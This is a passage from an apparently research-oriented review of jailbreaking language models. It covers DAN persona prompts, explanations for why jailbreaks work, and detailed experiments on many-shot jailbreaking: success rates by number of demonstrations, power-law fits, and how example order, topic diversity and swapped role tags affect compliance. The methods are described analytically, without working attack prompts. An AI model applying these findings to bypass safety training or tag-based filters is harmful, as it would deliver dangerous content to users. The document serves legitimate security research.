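| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

Impersonation was the most popular family and appeared in 51 per cent of the conversations. It includes "virtual AI" role plays, in which the model plays another AI. These are the closest match in this scheme to a superior-model persona. Privilege escalation here covers claims of administrator rights, claims that the model is already jailbroken, and typographical tricks such as capital letters. It did worse than most other families, whereas two of the three privilege patterns ranked at the top in the study by Liu and colleagues. Because the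 definitions differ, the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat the 2023 ranking as a general fact about personas.

DAN prompts succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, or 31.8 per cent. They worked at least once on each of the four tasks where students tried them: physical harm, non-physical harm, revealing the secret word and revealing the system prompt. Giarrusso and colleagues call DAN the most effective composite strategy after excluding one unusually easy task. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is about 16 to 53 per cent, and it should be wider if some students tried DAN more than once. DAN probably did better than a plain request, but its exact rank is uncertain.

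The students also chose their own techniques. A student who had failed with a plain request might have turned to DAN, and most conversations combined several techniques, so the rates don't isolate the effect of any of them. The target was Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text, which developers of leading models would not consider hard to jailbreak. GPT-3.5 and the original GPT-4 are several generations old, so none of these rates is a good guide to how a leading model of 2026 responds to a persona. The challenge does show that a jailbreak from the winter of 2022–23 could still work years later on a model whose developers had fewer resources.

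### Why a claimed identity might work

Wei and colleagues proposed the most influential account of the conflict between helpfulness and refusal, which they call competing objectives. On this account, a jailbreak makes refusing go strongly against the model's training to continue text plausibly and follow instructions. They say DAN does this in two ways. It gives dense instructions for playing the character, which the model has been trained to follow. It also tells the model to begin its answers with the character's name, as in a script. After such an opening, a refusal is unlikely because one seldom follows similar text in the training data.

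They tested the idea on simpler prompts that isolated each part. One prompt asked GPT-4 to open its answer with an enthusiastic phrase, and GPT-4 then gave harmful information. When they replaced the phrase with a neutral greeting, it no longer did. Another prompt set rules that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. When they reversed the rules to encourage apologies, GPT-4 produced no prohibited answers to any request in the test set. Each comparison changes one thing at a time, which isn't possible with the collections of shared prompts. The results support the account of the parts that DAN has in common with the test prompts, but they don't show whether claiming to be a different or better model adds anything.

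The explanation that helpfulness overrode safety also fits almost any successful jailbreak after the fact, so it is informative only where it predicts which change to a prompt will make the jailbreak fail. Wei and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a prominent hypothesis and said that the reasons for such failures were not sufficiently understood.

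Wei and colleagues offered a second explanation, mismatched generalisation, mainly for encoded and other unusual requests. Safety training covers a narrower range of text than the model's initial training, so the model can understand some prompts that it never learned to refuse. This may explain the later history of DAN better than competing objectives does. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse the known versions, and the model learned their wording rather than the general idea, then small changes would make a prompt work again, as Shen and colleagues found. (A separate filter for known phrases would produce the same result.) *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the idea with the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time may succeed together.

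Another possible cause is that the model can't check the claim. A chat model receives text and can't look up its version number or inspect its weights. Its only information about its identity comes from its training and the system prompt. If a user says the company has upgraded the assistant, the model has no independent record to compare this with. Rejecting every such statement wouldn't work either, since developers often use the system prompt to give an assistant a new name and character. This explanation is inferred from how chat models take in text, not from experiments.

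The argument explains why the model can't refute the claim, but not why the claim should affect its answers. A bank clerk who can't confirm that a caller is the chief executive can still refuse to transfer the money. Instructions for a bomb are as dangerous from a new model as from an old one, so a model could treat the upgrade as real and still refuse. For the persona to work, the model has to treat its identity as relevant to what it may answer. It might do so because of competing objectives, since playing the character is itself an instruction. It might also infer from the description what sort of speaker it is supposed to be and continue accordingly, an idea that theories of in-context learning make more precise. If the model gives a user's claim the authority of a developer's, training it to rank instructions by their source should help, even though it still can't check the claim.

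## Experiments on the number of fabricated dialogues

The jailbreak prompts that people shared in 2023 contained almost no example dialogues, so they provide little evidence about in-context learning. Most evidence on fabricated dialogues comes from experiments in which researchers wrote the dialogues themselves and varied the number in the prompt.

### Few-shot attacks in 2023

*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) lists "few-shot hacking" as a type of jailbreak. Its example uses sentiment labels, much like the three film reviews.

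Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* and named it the In-Context Attack. (This is a different team from the Wei and colleagues who proposed competing objectives.) The demonstrations could be about different subjects from the target request, so the same few worked for many requests. Each attack took only one call to the model, unlike a search such as PAIR.

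They tested three open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They report an 81 per cent success rate against GPT-4 on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. On Vicuna, ten demonstrations raised the success rate from 1 to 87 per cent, according to a later summary in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026).

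At the time, few models could take many more demonstrations than that, because a model's context window limits how much text it can process at once. During 2023, the longest windows grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, the length of several novels. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) used prompts of up to nearly 70,000 tokens. If the longest of these held 205 exchanges, the largest number in the paper's table of results, each exchange took about 340 tokens, and a 4,000-token window would have held about a dozen.

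Longer context windows therefore mean that developers have to find out whether a hundred or a thousand demonstrations can overcome a model's safety training, even if ten can't. Moderately strong safety training may be enough if the effect levels off, but if it keeps growing, every extension of the context window lets attackers strengthen the attack by adding more demonstrations.

### How the many-shot experiment worked

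Anil and colleagues, who included researchers from Anthropic, first generated hundreds of harmful exchanges with a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled the exchanges, formatted them as an ordinary dialogue between a user and the assistant, added the target question at the end and sent everything to the target model as a single query. This plain version of the attack requires access through an API, because chat sites such as ChatGPT don't let users insert invented earlier turns.

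To compare different numbers of demonstrations, the team built one long prompt for each target question and cut exchanges from the beginning to make the shorter ones. For example, the prompt with 8 demonstrations contained the last 8 exchanges of the prompt with 128 and ended with the same target question. This keeps chance differences between questions from affecting the comparison. However, it doesn't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of prompt length, since the two grow together.

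The experiment had three kinds of task:

- **Malicious use.** The questions asked for help with things that AI companies' usage policies forbid, in four categories. An answer counted as a jailbreak if Claude 2.0, acting as the judge, found that it was potentially harmful and didn't refuse or push back. The judge agreed with human labels on about 98 per cent of 2,000 test cases.
- **Malevolent personality.** These were yes-or-no questions that probe for traits such as psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. The jailbroken answer was the one that a person with the trait would give.
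- **Opportunities to insult.** The questions were harmless, for example about Cantonese opera or buying a guitar, and the jailbroken answer insulted the user.

Only the malicious-use questions could give an attacker useful information. The psychopathy-test questions are still convenient for measuring how behaviour changes with the number of demonstrations, because a "yes" is easy to score and takes up little space in the prompt.

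### Results on Claude 2.0

The table shows the percentage of malicious-use questions to which Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, gave a harmful answer.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
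| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 256 questions per category, in which case 0.4 per cent is one answer. With four demonstrations, the attack had almost no effect. A researcher who stopped at eight demonstrations would have concluded that Claude 2.0 was safe from fabricated dialogues, and one who stopped at 16 would have seen signs of vulnerability in only one category.

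Anil and colleagues sum up these results by saying that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 demonstrations and works consistently with 256. For malicious use, the first claim is right but the second is too strong, because with 205 demonstrations the model still gave no harmful answer to most of the violent or hateful requests. The second claim fits the other two tasks better. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations and more than 90 per cent of the time after 256. On four of the malevolent traits, it gave the jailbroken answer almost every time after more than 128 demonstrations.

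The number of demonstrations an attacker needs depends heavily on the behaviour they want to elicit. Reaching a 50 per cent success rate on Claude 2.0 took about 8 demonstrations for insults, about 128 for deceptive content and more than 205 for violent or hateful content. This may be because safety training had made some refusals much firmer than others, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The team saw no plateau in the rate of harmful answers, even with the longest prompts, which had nearly 70,000 tokens. The results for three of the four categories support this, as their rates rose by between 10 and 22 percentage points from 128 to 205 demonstrations. The rate for discriminatory content rose by only 3 points, which could be chance, so it may have been levelling off.

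### Five models on the personality questions

Only the personality test covered all five models: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. Around 128 demonstrations were enough to make all five adopt the psychopathic answers at rates close to 100 per cent. Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many demonstrations it could take. The team left out Google's models because those models didn't provide the probabilities the analysis needed.

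The effect appeared in five models from four developers, which is good evidence that it wasn't peculiar to Claude. But it doesn't show that 128 demonstrations jailbreak any model, because the test used yes-or-no questions. A model that answered these at random would choose the psychopathic answer about half the time, so the attack needs to change the model's behavior less than it would to elicit a page of forbidden instructions. At 128 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 answered nearly all of the personality questions as the attacker wanted but fulfilled fewer than a third of the requests for violent or hateful content.

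### The power law

Because a success rate can't show any change while the attack is still failing, Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers they had prepared in advance. They found that it followed a simple formula in all three kinds of task:

−E[log P(harmful answer | n demonstrations)] = C·n^(−α) + K

On the left, P is the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful answer after a prompt with n demonstrations. E is the average over many target questions and selections of demonstrations. The whole left side is the expected negative log-likelihood.

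On the right, n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the starting height of the curve, since n^(−α) equals 1 when n is 1. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls. K is a floor that the curve approaches as the attacker adds demonstrations.

If K is zero, taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line:

log(negative log-likelihood) = log C − α·log n

That is why researchers plot these results with logarithmic scales on both axes. The line's height is the intercept and its steepness is the exponent. If K is above zero, the line flattens towards the right.

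In an invented case with C = 100, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the exponent of 0.5 means dividing by the square root of n.

| Demonstrations (n) | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of an answer with that value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 ÷ 2 = 50 | about 2 in 10²² |
| 64 | 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 | about 4 in a million |
| 256 | 100 ÷ 16 = 6.25 | about 1 in 500 |

Every time the attacker quadruples the number of demonstrations, the negative log-likelihood halves. Getting from 6.25 to 3.125 would take 1,024 demonstrations. The returns diminish, but adding demonstrations always lowers the negative log-likelihood further. With a lower exponent of α = 0.25, each halving would take 16 times as many demonstrations.

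If the floor K were 5 instead of 0, the value at 256 demonstrations would be 11.25, and no number of demonstrations could bring it below 5. For lasting protection, a developer would want either an exponent near zero or a high floor, because raising C only means that the attacker needs a longer prompt.

The formula has a defect at the other end. With no demonstrations, n is zero and n^(−α) becomes infinite, although a model obviously gives some finite probability to a harmful answer when the prompt contains only the question. In an appendix, the team tried a "bounded" version:

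negative log-likelihood = C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

Here n_c is roughly the number of demonstrations at which the curve starts to bend downward. With no demonstrations, the formula gives C + K, and when n is much larger than n_c, it behaves like the simple power law. The formula fitted the psychopathy results well even for small n. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the good fit may be partly because the formula has an extra adjustable parameter, and they say the exact form of the law is still unsettled.

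A developer can use the law to forecast by measuring a model with up to 64 demonstrations, drawing the line and estimating what would happen with 128. It is riskier to extend the line from a few hundred demonstrations to the tens of thousands that a very long context window could hold, because a floor might not show up until far beyond the measured range and the team published the curves without error bars.

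### Why 6.25 is not a success rate

In the invented case, 256 demonstrations lower the negative log-likelihood to 6.25, a probability of about 0.2 per cent for one exact wording. The attack could succeed far more often than that, because a judge would accept many other answers.

The probability of the prepared answer can be far lower than the rate of harmful answers. For the malicious-use questions, the negative log-likelihoods in Anil and colleagues' plots lie roughly between 400 and 560, because the measure adds up all the tokens of a long answer. Even a value of 400 means a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point. Yet with 64 demonstrations, the most shown in those plots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers, though not the prepared ones, to between 14 and 37 per cent of the questions.

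The second problem, which would remain even if each question had only one possible harmful answer, is that the formula averages logarithms, which hides differences between questions. Suppose two target questions have negative log-likelihoods of 1 and 11.5. The model gives the harmful answer to the first 37 per cent of the time and to the second almost never, so its average success rate is about 18 per cent. The formula would give 0.2 per cent, because it uses the average negative log-likelihood, 6.25.

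The two measures agree much more closely on the yes-or-no questions, where the jailbroken answer is a single word. If the negative log-likelihood of that word is 0.01, the model will give it 99 per cent of the time. The power law therefore predicts the model's behaviour most directly in the personality results, while for malicious use it is better to read the curve alongside the success rates.

### The same curve on harmless tasks

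If fabricated dialogues work through in-context learning, harmless demonstrations should have a similar effect on harmless tasks. Anil and colleagues tested this with six standard question sets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic problems and common-sense questions. Using the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, they measured the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer as they added worked examples. It fell according to a power law on these tasks too.

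This resemblance is the main experimental reason to think that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to a forbidden task. If it is, 100 harmful exchanges in a prompt make a harmful answer more probable for the same reason that 100 answered trivia questions make a correct next answer more probable. Developers who weaken the process that makes the attack work could then also weaken the model's useful ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

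The evidence is suggestive but indirect. Power laws turn up in many unrelated systems, so two curves can have the same shape for different reasons. The harmless tests also used a base model, whereas the attacks targeted models with safety training. The team says only that the result provides "some evidence" of a connection. Stronger evidence would come from changing something inside the model and seeing both abilities rise or fall together, or from theories that predict the curve in advance.

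### Larger models and steeper curves

The team then ran the attack on Claude 2.0 family models of several sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach the same probability of a harmful answer, because their curves had larger exponents. In the invented case above, a model with an exponent of 0.5 needs 64 demonstrations to get from 100 to 12.5, while one with an exponent of 0.75 needs 16.

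Anil and colleagues found this worrying, since a developer who makes a model larger to improve it might also make it easier to jailbreak. Their appendix complicates the picture. Using an older family of models with up to 52 billion parameters, they looked at two harmless tasks, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On both, a formula made of two separate parts fitted the results:

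negative log-likelihood = (a part that depends only on the number of demonstrations) + (a part that depends only on the model's size)

In this formula, larger models start from a better position but don't learn faster from the examples, because the exponent is the same for all models. The formula didn't fit the psychopathy questions.

The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose n demonstrations contribute the same amount, 100·n^(−0.5), in two models, but the smaller model has an additional constant of 50. Between 4 and 64 demonstrations, the larger model's value falls from 50 to 12.5, a factor of 4, while the smaller model's value falls from 100 to 62.5, a factor of 1.6. Straight lines through each pair of points on logarithmic axes would give exponents of 0.5 and 0.17, misleadingly suggesting that the larger model learns much faster. A difference in slope is therefore hard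 to interpret unless the researchers have also determined the constant.

Whether the difference is in the floor or the exponent hardly matters to an attacker, because in either case the larger model reaches a given probability with fewer demonstrations. It matters for forecasting, because the two lead to different predictions for longer prompts. All of these comparisons are between models with similar training, so they show the effect of size when other things are equal, which is seldom true of models from different developers.

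### A second test by the same team

Some members of the team repeated the experiment with separate code on HarmBench, a public benchmark that already had published results for other attacks on Claude 2.0. They used its 200 standard harmful behaviours and took the demonstrations from answers collected during HarmBench's attacks on other models.

With 128 demonstrations, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded on 62 behaviours (31 per cent). PAIR, the next best attack, succeeded on 4 (2 per cent), and asking directly never worked. Combining the demonstrations with other known jailbreaks raised the success rate to around 40 per cent.

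The comparison wasn't perfectly matched, because GPT-4 judged the many-shot answers while HarmBench's own classifier had judged the others. This probably didn't favour the many-shot attack. On 200,000 sample answers, the two judges disagreed 9 per cent of the time, and in most of those cases HarmBench's classifier labelled the answer harmful and GPT-4 did not. The team also thought its results might be too low, since some HarmBench categories had few examples for building demonstrations.

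The 31 per cent is lower than most of the rates in the first experiment, where 128 demonstrations succeeded on between 29 and 64 per cent of questions, depending on the category. The requests were different, and HarmBench's standard is stricter, as it requires the answer to carry out the harmful behaviour or clearly attempt to. The attack still became stronger with more demonstrations in both experiments. Anil and colleagues call the HarmBench experiment an unofficial replication, which is fair, because the same team ran it on the same target model.

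### Small open models

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, repeated the measurement on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They increased the number of demonstrations in steps of two, up to 48, which was about as many as would fit in the 8,192-token context window, and averaged the results at each step over 100 target questions. Panickssery had also worked on the original study, so this check isn't fully independent either, but anyone can download the model and repeat the experiment.

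They found the power law again with three different sources of harmful exchanges. They also had two other models judge the answers. The attack was generally ineffective with no demonstrations or with four, and on one set of harmful questions 94 per cent of the answers were appropriate after four. With 48, the model was highly susceptible. Their curves can't be compared directly with those for Claude 2.0, because they averaged the negative log-likelihood over the tokens of each answer instead of summing it.

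Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025), in *PANDAS*, attacked five open models, mostly of about 8 billion parameters and including Llama 3.1 8B, and didn't find that more demonstrations consistently made the attack more successful. One explanation they offer is that small models accept long prompts but make poor use of the text far back in them. Another is that a developer may have trained a model on many-shot attacks of a certain length, which would make it more resistant at that length than at others.

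The results may also differ partly because *PANDAS* reports success rates, whereas the smooth curve on Llama 3.1 shows negative log-likelihood. That measure can keep falling even if the model is no more likely to comply, so a power law in it doesn't guarantee that 128 demonstrations will succeed more often than 64.

### Where things stood in 2026

All five models in the original experiment are now several generations old. Anil and colleagues told many other developers about the attack at a meeting before publishing, so those companies have had time to respond.

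In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested four newer open-weight models. They supplied between 4 and 128 demonstrations as earlier turns of the conversation, mixing harmful exchanges with harmless ones in varying proportions, and then asked 1,404 harmful questions from three benchmarks, twice each. A classifier recorded whether the model refused, so "compliance" here means only that the model did not refuse.

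Without any demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 33.8 per cent of the harmful questions, Google's Gemma 4 31B with 22.4 per cent, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3.1 32B with 15.7 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 10.3 per cent. If Llama complied with a third of the questions during an attack, the attack might therefore have had no effect.

Three of the four models complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations rose. With 64 demonstrations, 48 of them harmful, Llama's compliance rate rose by 17 percentage points to about 51 per cent, and Gemma's roughly tripled to 68 per cent. The order of the demonstrations also affected the results. Gemma 4 came out in 2026, two years after *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, so newer models can still be vulnerable to the attack.

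GPT-OSS-20B was the exception. Its compliance stayed low at every number of demonstrations, and the researchers detected only small variation. Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained it specifically to resist many-shot attacks, but they couldn't check this. If they are right, the earlier finding about size needs a qualification, because training seems to matter more than size between models from different developers. GPT-OSS-20B is larger than Llama 3.1 8B and resists far better, but Gemma 4, which is larger still, was affected the most.

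The most relevant evidence on OpenAI's closed models is the preprint by Polyakov and Kuznetsov, who work for the security company Adversa AI. They report that an attack based on few-shot pattern completion got past GPT-5.4's safety training in 24 per cent of their HarmBench tests, but never worked on six of the ten OpenAI models they surveyed. Harmful demonstrations in a plain question-and-answer format, like those of the 2023 In-Context Attack, never worked on GPT-5.4.

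That zero comes from only 50 attempts, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. The prompts also contained only a handful of examples. Claude 2.0 would have passed such a test in 2023, yet the attack worked on it once prompts contained dozens of demonstrations. GPT-5.4 may well be more robust than Claude 2.0, as GPT-OSS-20B is, but neither of these 2026 studies tested a leading closed model with hundreds of fabricated dialogues.

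## Experiments on what the model learns from the examples

A model could learn at least three things from a series of fabricated exchanges: that the assistant in this conversation always complies, that it answers harmful requests in particular, or merely that answers here have a certain layout. An attack made up entirely of harmful exchanges can't show which of these the model learned, because every exchange fits all three.

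Dai and Patel separated the first two by adding harmless exchanges, in which the assistant helps with an ordinary request. If the model learns only that the assistant complies, an example where the assistant gives a soup recipe should make the model as willing to answer a harmful request as an example where it gives instructions for a crime.

### Three hypotheses

Dai and Patel compared three hypotheses about which examples determine whether a model complies with a harmful request at the end of the prompt.

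| Hypothesis | What determines compliance | If harmful examples replace harmless ones | If harmless examples are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total count | the number of compliant examples of either kind | no change | rises |
| Harmful count | the number of harmful examples only | rises | no change |
| Joint count | both numbers, with different weights | usually rises | rises (amplification) or falls (dilution) |

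According to the harmful-count hypothesis, only harmful exchanges give the model evidence against its usual behaviour. Harmless exchanges give it no new information because it already answers ordinary requests.

The harmful requests came from RedTeam-2K, a public collection, and the harmless ones mostly from UltraChat, a set of general conversations. One model, altered so that it no longer refused, wrote the answers to both, which kept the writing style similar. The harmless examples came before the harmful ones, except in the tests of example order. One of the 1,404 test requests followed the examples.

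WildGuard, the classifier used to detect refusals, counted every other answer as compliance, even if it was evasive or useless. If a model lost track of the conversation after 64 examples and rambled harmlessly, its compliance rate would go up. The study used no other classifier, so an error that WildGuard makes more often after certain kinds of prompt would look like a change in the model's behavior. The four open-weight models are also fairly small, so the results may not carry over to the leading closed models.

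### The total number doesn't predict compliance

In the first test, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of examples at each of six levels from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share among 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. Under the total-count hypothesis, compliance should not change with the harmful share. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share, and the differences were far larger than chance would produce at every total.

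The harmful and harmless requests also differed in topic, length and wording, any of which might have caused this. To check, the researchers had a model rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so that a request for instructions on building a bomb became one about building a PC. They also tried harmless questions from OR-Bench, a benchmark of questions that sound risky but aren't. The three models showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that they respond to whether the request in an example is harmful and not just to how it looks.

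Dai and Patel conclude that all four models distinguish the two kinds of example, but the evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weak. Its compliance varied significantly at four of the six totals with the UltraChat examples, at two with the OR-Bench examples, and at none with the rewritten requests. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responds to examples of any kind, so this experiment can't show much about how it tells the two kinds apart.

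### What harmless examples change

When the total is fixed, adding a harmful example means removing a harmless one, so the first test can't show which of the two matters. In a second test, the researchers kept the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They summarised the results with a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of compliance (the chance of complying divided by the chance of refusing):

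log(odds of compliance) = β₀ + β₁·log(harmful examples + 1) + β₂·log(harmless examples + 1)

The coefficient β₂ distinguishes the hypotheses. It is zero if only harmful examples count, negative if harmless examples dilute the attack and positive if they amplify it. For scale, the third column below gives the effect of 31 harmless examples on a model that would comply half the time without them, calculated from the formula with natural logarithms.

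| Model | β₂ | 50% compliance becomes | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.20 | 33% | dilution |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.18 | 35% | dilution |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.01 | 49% | no significant effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.03 | 53% | slight amplification |

GPT-OSS-20B's compliance rate was always well below 50 per cent. From its actual starting rate of about 10 per cent, the same calculation gives a rise of about one percentage point. Dai and Patel guess that any training the model had against many-shot attacks didn't include mixtures.

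In Llama, the dilution reversed the attack's effect. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied with about 23 per cent of the harmful requests, 10.5 percentage points less than with no examples. Since all 64 examples showed the assistant complying, this drop is very hard to explain if Llama was learning that the assistant always complies.

Dai and Patel suggest that harmless exchanges reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, even when they have nothing to do with safety. Bayesian theories of in-context learning offer a more precise version of this idea. It fits the results, but a simpler explanation might too. Each added example makes the prompt longer, so the harmful examples become a smaller part of it and might have less influence. Replacing the harmless exchanges with unrelated text of the same length would help distinguish between these explanations.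 The harmful examples' distance from the final request can't explain the results, because the harmless examples were at the start of the prompt and the harmful ones stayed next to the request.

### At which stage of training the effect disappears

The Allen Institute, unlike most developers, released OLMo as it was after each stage of its later training, so Dai and Patel could repeat the second test on three versions. The first came after supervised fine-tuning on example answers. The second came after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The third was the finished model, after a further stage of reinforcement learning.

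In the version with only supervised fine-tuning, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The coefficient for harmless examples, β₂, was +0.09, which would raise compliance from 50 to 58 per cent after 31 examples. After DPO, β₂ was −0.01 and no longer significant. The final training stage lowered compliance overall but left β₂ unchanged.

The paper's abstract calls preference optimisation the critical stage that stops harmless examples from increasing harmful compliance. The researchers think the model before this stage hadn't separated general cooperation from answering harmful requests, so a cooperative conversation also weakened its refusals. Later in the paper they say only that the change "coincides" with preference optimisation. This wording is safer because they compared only one series of models, in which each stage changed both the training data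 and the method. The preference-optimisation data might have had the same effect if used in another round of supervised fine-tuning. The result does locate the change between two versions of OLMo, which anyone can download and study.

### The order of the examples

The order of the examples mattered a lot, though none of the three hypotheses gives it a role. Dai and Patel arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in five ways. Llama, OLMo and Gemma all complied most often when the harmful examples came last, just before the test request. They complied less when the two kinds alternated or came in random order, and least when the harmful examples were at the beginning or in the middle. Moving the harmful examples from first to last raised compliance by about 35 percentage points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. Order made almost no difference for GPT-OSS-20B.

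Placing the harmful examples at the beginning or in the middle gave nearly the same results, so their effect seems to depend on whether some of them are near the request. With 16 harmful examples out of 64, Gemma complied with 51 per cent of requests when the harmful examples came last and with between 22 and 32 per cent in the other arrangements, compared with 22 per cent when there were no examples.

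In the regression, where harmless examples always came before the harmful ones, they made no significant difference to OLMo's compliance. But when 32 harmless examples came after the harmful ones, OLMo complied much less often. Its compliance therefore doesn't depend only on the number of harmful examples.

Anil and colleagues measured their power law for many-shot jailbreaking with prompts that contained only harmful exchanges, so the most recent examples were always harmful. The power law describes what happens as such a run gets longer, and doesn't predict the effect of the same number of harmful exchanges scattered through a long, mostly ordinary conversation.

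### Copying the layout without complying

To test whether models learn only a layout from the examples, Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same words, using the neutral label "Answer:" in one version and a cheerful offer to help in another. They then recorded how often the model's own answer began the same way and whether it refused.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86 to 92 per cent of its answers, whatever the share of harmful examples. Over the same range of shares, its compliance went from 10.5 points below the rate without examples to 17 points above it. Llama also put the label in front of 87 per cent of its refusals and copied the offer to help in about half of them. It had learned the layout, and this had little to do with whether it answered the question.

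Gemma, by contrast, almost never copied either opening when it refused, but it copied the offer to help about half the time when it complied. OLMo behaved more like Llama but copied less. GPT-OSS-20B mostly gave a standard refusal that didn't follow the examples' layout.

Dai and Patel infer that refusal in Gemma overrides everything else it has learned from the prompt, and that Gemma copies an opening only when it is already set to comply. The figures don't establish that order. The opening comes first in the answer, so a model that happens to begin with an offer to help might then comply because of it, as the competing-objectives account of jailbreaks predicts. Adding the offer to the examples did raise compliance in Llama and OLMo, but it lowered compliance in Gemma, and the researchers could only guess why.

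At least for Llama, these results rule out the most reassuring of the three lessons, that the examples teach only a layout. If that were true, Llama would have kept refusing at about its usual rate in the new layout, whatever the examples were about.

### Examples from other topics

An attacker may not be able to write examples of the answers they want. In the case Anil and colleagues give, someone who wants help with a biological weapon can't fill a prompt with good answers on the subject unless they already have them. It therefore matters whether examples about one kind of harm make a model comply with requests for another.

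Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with questions about deception. The attack failed when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but when they came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as with examples of deception. The team concludes that the examples must be diverse, and suggests that a long and varied enough prompt might work as a universal jailbreak.

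Deception was a favourable case. The appendix reports the same test with each of the four malicious-use categories as the target, always leaving that category out of the examples. The attack was weaker on most of them, though it still grew stronger with more examples. A model seems to learn something that carries over to new topics, but not perfectly.

The finding that narrow examples fail has less support, because the paper shows it only for discrimination examples and deception questions. These two categories may also differ in form. In the samples the paper prints, the answer about discrimination is an argumentative essay, while the answers in the other three categories are numbered steps. The varied examples might have worked because they were varied, or because many of them had the same form as an answer about deception. Testing narrow examples from another category that consists of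 instructions could separate these explanations.

When the team repeated the attack on HarmBench, examples from the same category as the target request made it somewhat more successful, mainly when the prompt contained few examples. The researchers say that this choice "neither makes nor breaks the attack". HarmBench has too few requests in each category to fill a long prompt, so they had to repeat some, and the prompts they compared weren't quite equally varied.

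Together with the results of Dai and Patel, this shows that the models learn something more general than a rule about a single topic, but more specific than a rule that the assistant complies with everything, since harmless examples don't have the same effect as harmful ones.

### Changing the role tags

A developer might try to detect fabricated dialogues by their repeated user and assistant tags. Anil and colleagues tested whether the attack depends on those tags by swapping them, translating them into another language, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". They used the harmless questions with insulting answers and measured the negative log-likelihood of the insults.

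The changes moved the curve's intercept considerably but left its exponent about the same. If anything, they made the attack stronger. The team tentatively suggests that safety training had used conversations with the normal tags, so it applied less well to anything else.

In the invented case from the previous section, with an intercept of 100 and an exponent of 0.5, it took 64 examples to bring the negative log-likelihood down to 12.5. If new tags lowered the intercept to 80, it would take 41 examples, because 80 ÷ √41 is about 12.5. If they raised it to 120, it would take about 92. An unfamiliar layout can therefore reduce or increase the number of examples an attack needs, but as long as the exponent stays the same, each further example still lowers the negative log-likelihood.

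The team also measured the model's internal activity to see how it processes unfamiliar tags. They calculated the average difference between the activity at user tags and at assistant tags in 1,000 ordinary conversations, which gave them a direction that separates the two roles. They then replaced the tags in other conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" for the user and "orange" for the assistant, and measured how closely the activity at each word aligned with that direction.

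Over the first few exchanges, "banana" came to resemble a user tag and "orange" an assistant tag. This happened even when the assistant spoke first, an unusual order that at first made the model swap the roles. The model can evidently infer from the conversation which label belongs to which speaker. This helps explain why strange tags don't stop the attack, though not why they might strengthen it. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the style of a passage can affect a model more than the tag around it.

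The team measured a correlation and didn't test whether changing the activity would change the model's answers. But a filter that looks only for the standard tags would miss some fabricated dialogues.

### The dispute over correct labels

Researchers had already argued about what models learn from examples in ordinary tasks. For the three film reviews, the question is whether the labels have to be right. If a model learns the rule from the examples, labeling the reviews at random should make it do much worse.

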